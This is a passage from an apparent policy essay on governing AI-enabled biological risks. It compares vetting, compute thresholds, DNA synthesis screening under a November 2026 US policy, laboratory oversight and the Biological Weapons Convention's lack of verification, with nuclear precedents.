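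Open general-purpose models are also close behind the leading ones. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap can be wider for particular skills, as in a hacking case the article describes. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and the Institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

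Supporters of vetting can reply that a delay still gives defenders time, as some people said of India's wait for a supercomputer. But a few months may not be enough. The new American policy on screening DNA orders will take about 11 months to come fully into force. If an open model matched today's restricted ones in seven months, it would arrive before that defence was ready. Vetting the leading models is therefore more useful when governments have already prepared their defences.

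Vetting also hinders medical work. A start-up, a student or a hospital in a poor country will find it harder than a famous university to prove that it is legitimate, and some will give up. Vetting also cannot exclude a trusted employee with harmful aims, a problem the weapons laboratories never solved. Chan and colleagues discuss giving qualified defenders, such as people who develop vaccines or track outbreaks, early access to the strongest models. That would reduce the obstacles to the work that matters most in an epidemic, but somebody would still have to decide who qualifies.

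### Computing

In the 1990s, US officials restricted computers by speed. Recent AI rules instead set a threshold for the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They usually require developers to report, test or secure models above the threshold, rather than forbidding anyone to train them.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Models covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | All | Revoked January 2025 |
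| US executive order, 2023 | 10²³ | Trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | General-purpose | Duties began August 2025 |
| California's 2025 law | More than 10²⁶ | General-purpose | Took effect January 2026 |

The Biden administration set the biological threshold a thousand times lower because biological models are much smaller than chatbots. A common way to estimate the number of operations used to train a model is to multiply its parameters by the pieces of data it was trained on, then by six. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, which gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than 20 times the old biological threshold, but about a fifth of the European one and a fiftieth of the Californian one. The European and Californian rules are also written for general-purpose models, so a specialised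 biological model would probably fall outside them whatever its size.

Even the biological threshold would have missed some of the most useful models. Outside estimates put the training of AlphaFold 2, which made protein structures predictable, at about 3 × 10²¹ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A hundred H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, could do that much arithmetic in 21 hours. The chip rule of November 2026 applies only from about 760 such chips.

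A government could lower the computing threshold again, but the new threshold would cover many harmless models. AlphaFold 2 succeeded because it had good data and a good design for a single task, and the amount of computing is a poor measure of either. Weapons codes likewise depended more on good test data than on a fast computer.

Defenders of computing thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. A developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts, which gives a regulator time to prepare, whereas the model can't be tested until it exists. This argument is persuasive for general-purpose models, because the most capable ones so far have usually needed the most computing. For specialised models, it would make more sense to assess the training data and what the finished model can do.

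Testing also has problems. Chan and colleagues point out that simple features, such as the length of a sequence, can be enough to solve some biological tests, so a high score may not show real ability. A low score does not prove that a model is safe. Computing thresholds are crude, but a regulator that replaced them with tests would be relying on a measure that experts still dispute.

### Materials and services

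Fissile material has been the most dependable point of control for nuclear weapons because it takes large plants to produce and inspectors can weigh it. The nearest equivalent in biology is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from commercial suppliers or make on benchtop machines. A design on a computer has to become physical before it can do any harm, and for many designs that happens when the DNA is synthesized.

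American companies began screening nucleic acid orders voluntarily. After researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, private organisations looked for ways to prevent misuse, and by the middle of the decade they had developed screening software, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Government guidance came later, mostly in reaction to events.

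On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter national policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check who their customers are, compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must normally block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

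The policy is being phased in and takes full effect in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems, so suppliers will no longer simply vouch for themselves.

DNA is much harder to control than uranium, because it is an everyday product and almost every order is harmless. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, ten of them from people with harmful aims. A screening system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag about 10,000 orders, of which only one in 1,100 is harmful. Staff then have to ask who each customer is and what the DNA is for. Inspectors who weigh uranium face less of this guesswork, because few people have any reason to own it in quantity.

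Critics of the November policy mostly object that it covers too little. It does not apply to companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal money. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, that it also applies only in the United States. In the same article, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work it must do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomes the policy, but expects it to create a great deal of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

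Screening could still extend beyond federally funded customers in two ways. Suppliers with many such customers may find it simpler to screen everybody, though nothing obliges them to. Foreign suppliers that want American customers may also adopt the same standards. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks this could spread screening without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

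Neither reply helps with suppliers that sell only to private customers. They can save money by not screening, and NTI notes that responsible companies already have to compete with firms that skip it. Major American DNA suppliers support a law for the whole market because those that already screen would gain if their competitors had to do it too. This is an unusual position for an industry facing regulation; supercomputer manufacturers in the 1990s wanted fewer rules.

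Researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in June 2026, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Congress has two bills before it, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. The House bill went to committee when its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine them. Until a bill becomes law, the policy rests on the president's authority, and a later president could change it.

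Oversight of laboratories has the same gap. The NIH's rules on genetic engineering, which Bloomfield and colleagues call the backbone of American biosafety policy, bind only institutions that take its grants. A separate federal programme covers everyone who holds certain listed pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the work. This programme resembles nuclear material control because officials know which laboratories hold which of them.

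Automated laboratories raise a newer problem, because a customer could order an experiment without being there. Chan and colleagues recommend that a person approve any step that affects safety, that AI systems have only the permissions they need, and that laboratories log what the systems do. These recommendations are not law, but they would cost relatively little to adopt now, while such laboratories are few.

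### Monitoring states

Most of these controls target individuals and small groups. A government can collect its own data, train its own models and make its own DNA, so the main restraint on states is the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins except for peaceful purposes.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories every year, but many do not. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors regularly visit chemical plants. If AI replaced experiments, outsiders would therefore have more information about work in chemistry than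 in biology.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then built a huge secret biological weapons programme. Other governments learned about it from physical accidents and from insiders. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and a decade later a senior scientist defected to Britain and described the programme.

If computation replaced much of the laboratory work, a programme would need fewer staff, buildings and field trials. There would be fewer accidents to notice and fewer people who might talk. The size of these reductions would depend on how well the models work. For now, people have to test the designs, so a serious programme would need laboratories. But laboratories are much easier to disguise than an underground explosion, because a vaccine institute has similar rooms and equipment.

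Banning the computation itself would add little, because the Convention already forbids developing biological weapons by any method, including on a computer. Inspectors would face the same difficulty as with Iran under Section T, and it would be greater because biology has many more innocent reasons for similar work. A vaccine designer, for example, may need to predict how a virus will change.

Members negotiated for six years to add inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Supporters thought visits would at least make cheating riskier and more expensive. Both arguments still apply. Visits to declared laboratories would reveal little about calculations, but they could show whether a laboratory's equipment and staff matched its stated purpose.

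The Convention's members set up a working group in December 2022 to consider verification again, but they have not agreed to any system of inspections. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work. AI could help analysts compare publications, purchases and satellite images, but it would rely on the same incomplete evidence they have now.

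Bloomfield and colleagues hope that countries will at least agree on common rules for hazardous data, because no country benefits when dangerous abilities spread to others. That reasoning is plausible for terrorism, which threatens most governments, but less plausible for a government that wants the abilities for itself. Shared data rules also would not reveal what such a government did in secret.

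Defences against disease do not depend on finding the programme first. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote much of their report to detecting outbreaks early, tracing their origins and recovering quickly. A government has less reason to prepare an attack that would probably fail or be traced to it. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals alongside DNA screening.

This approach has no close nuclear precedent, because no equivalent of a vaccine can protect a city from a nuclear explosion. It also avoids most of the burdens that controls place on research, and the same laboratories, vaccines and hospital beds are useful in a natural epidemic. But it is expensive, and it works only after people have begun to fall ill. Tracing an outbreak to its source can take years, as the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 has shown, so a government that planned an attack might still expect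 to escape blame.
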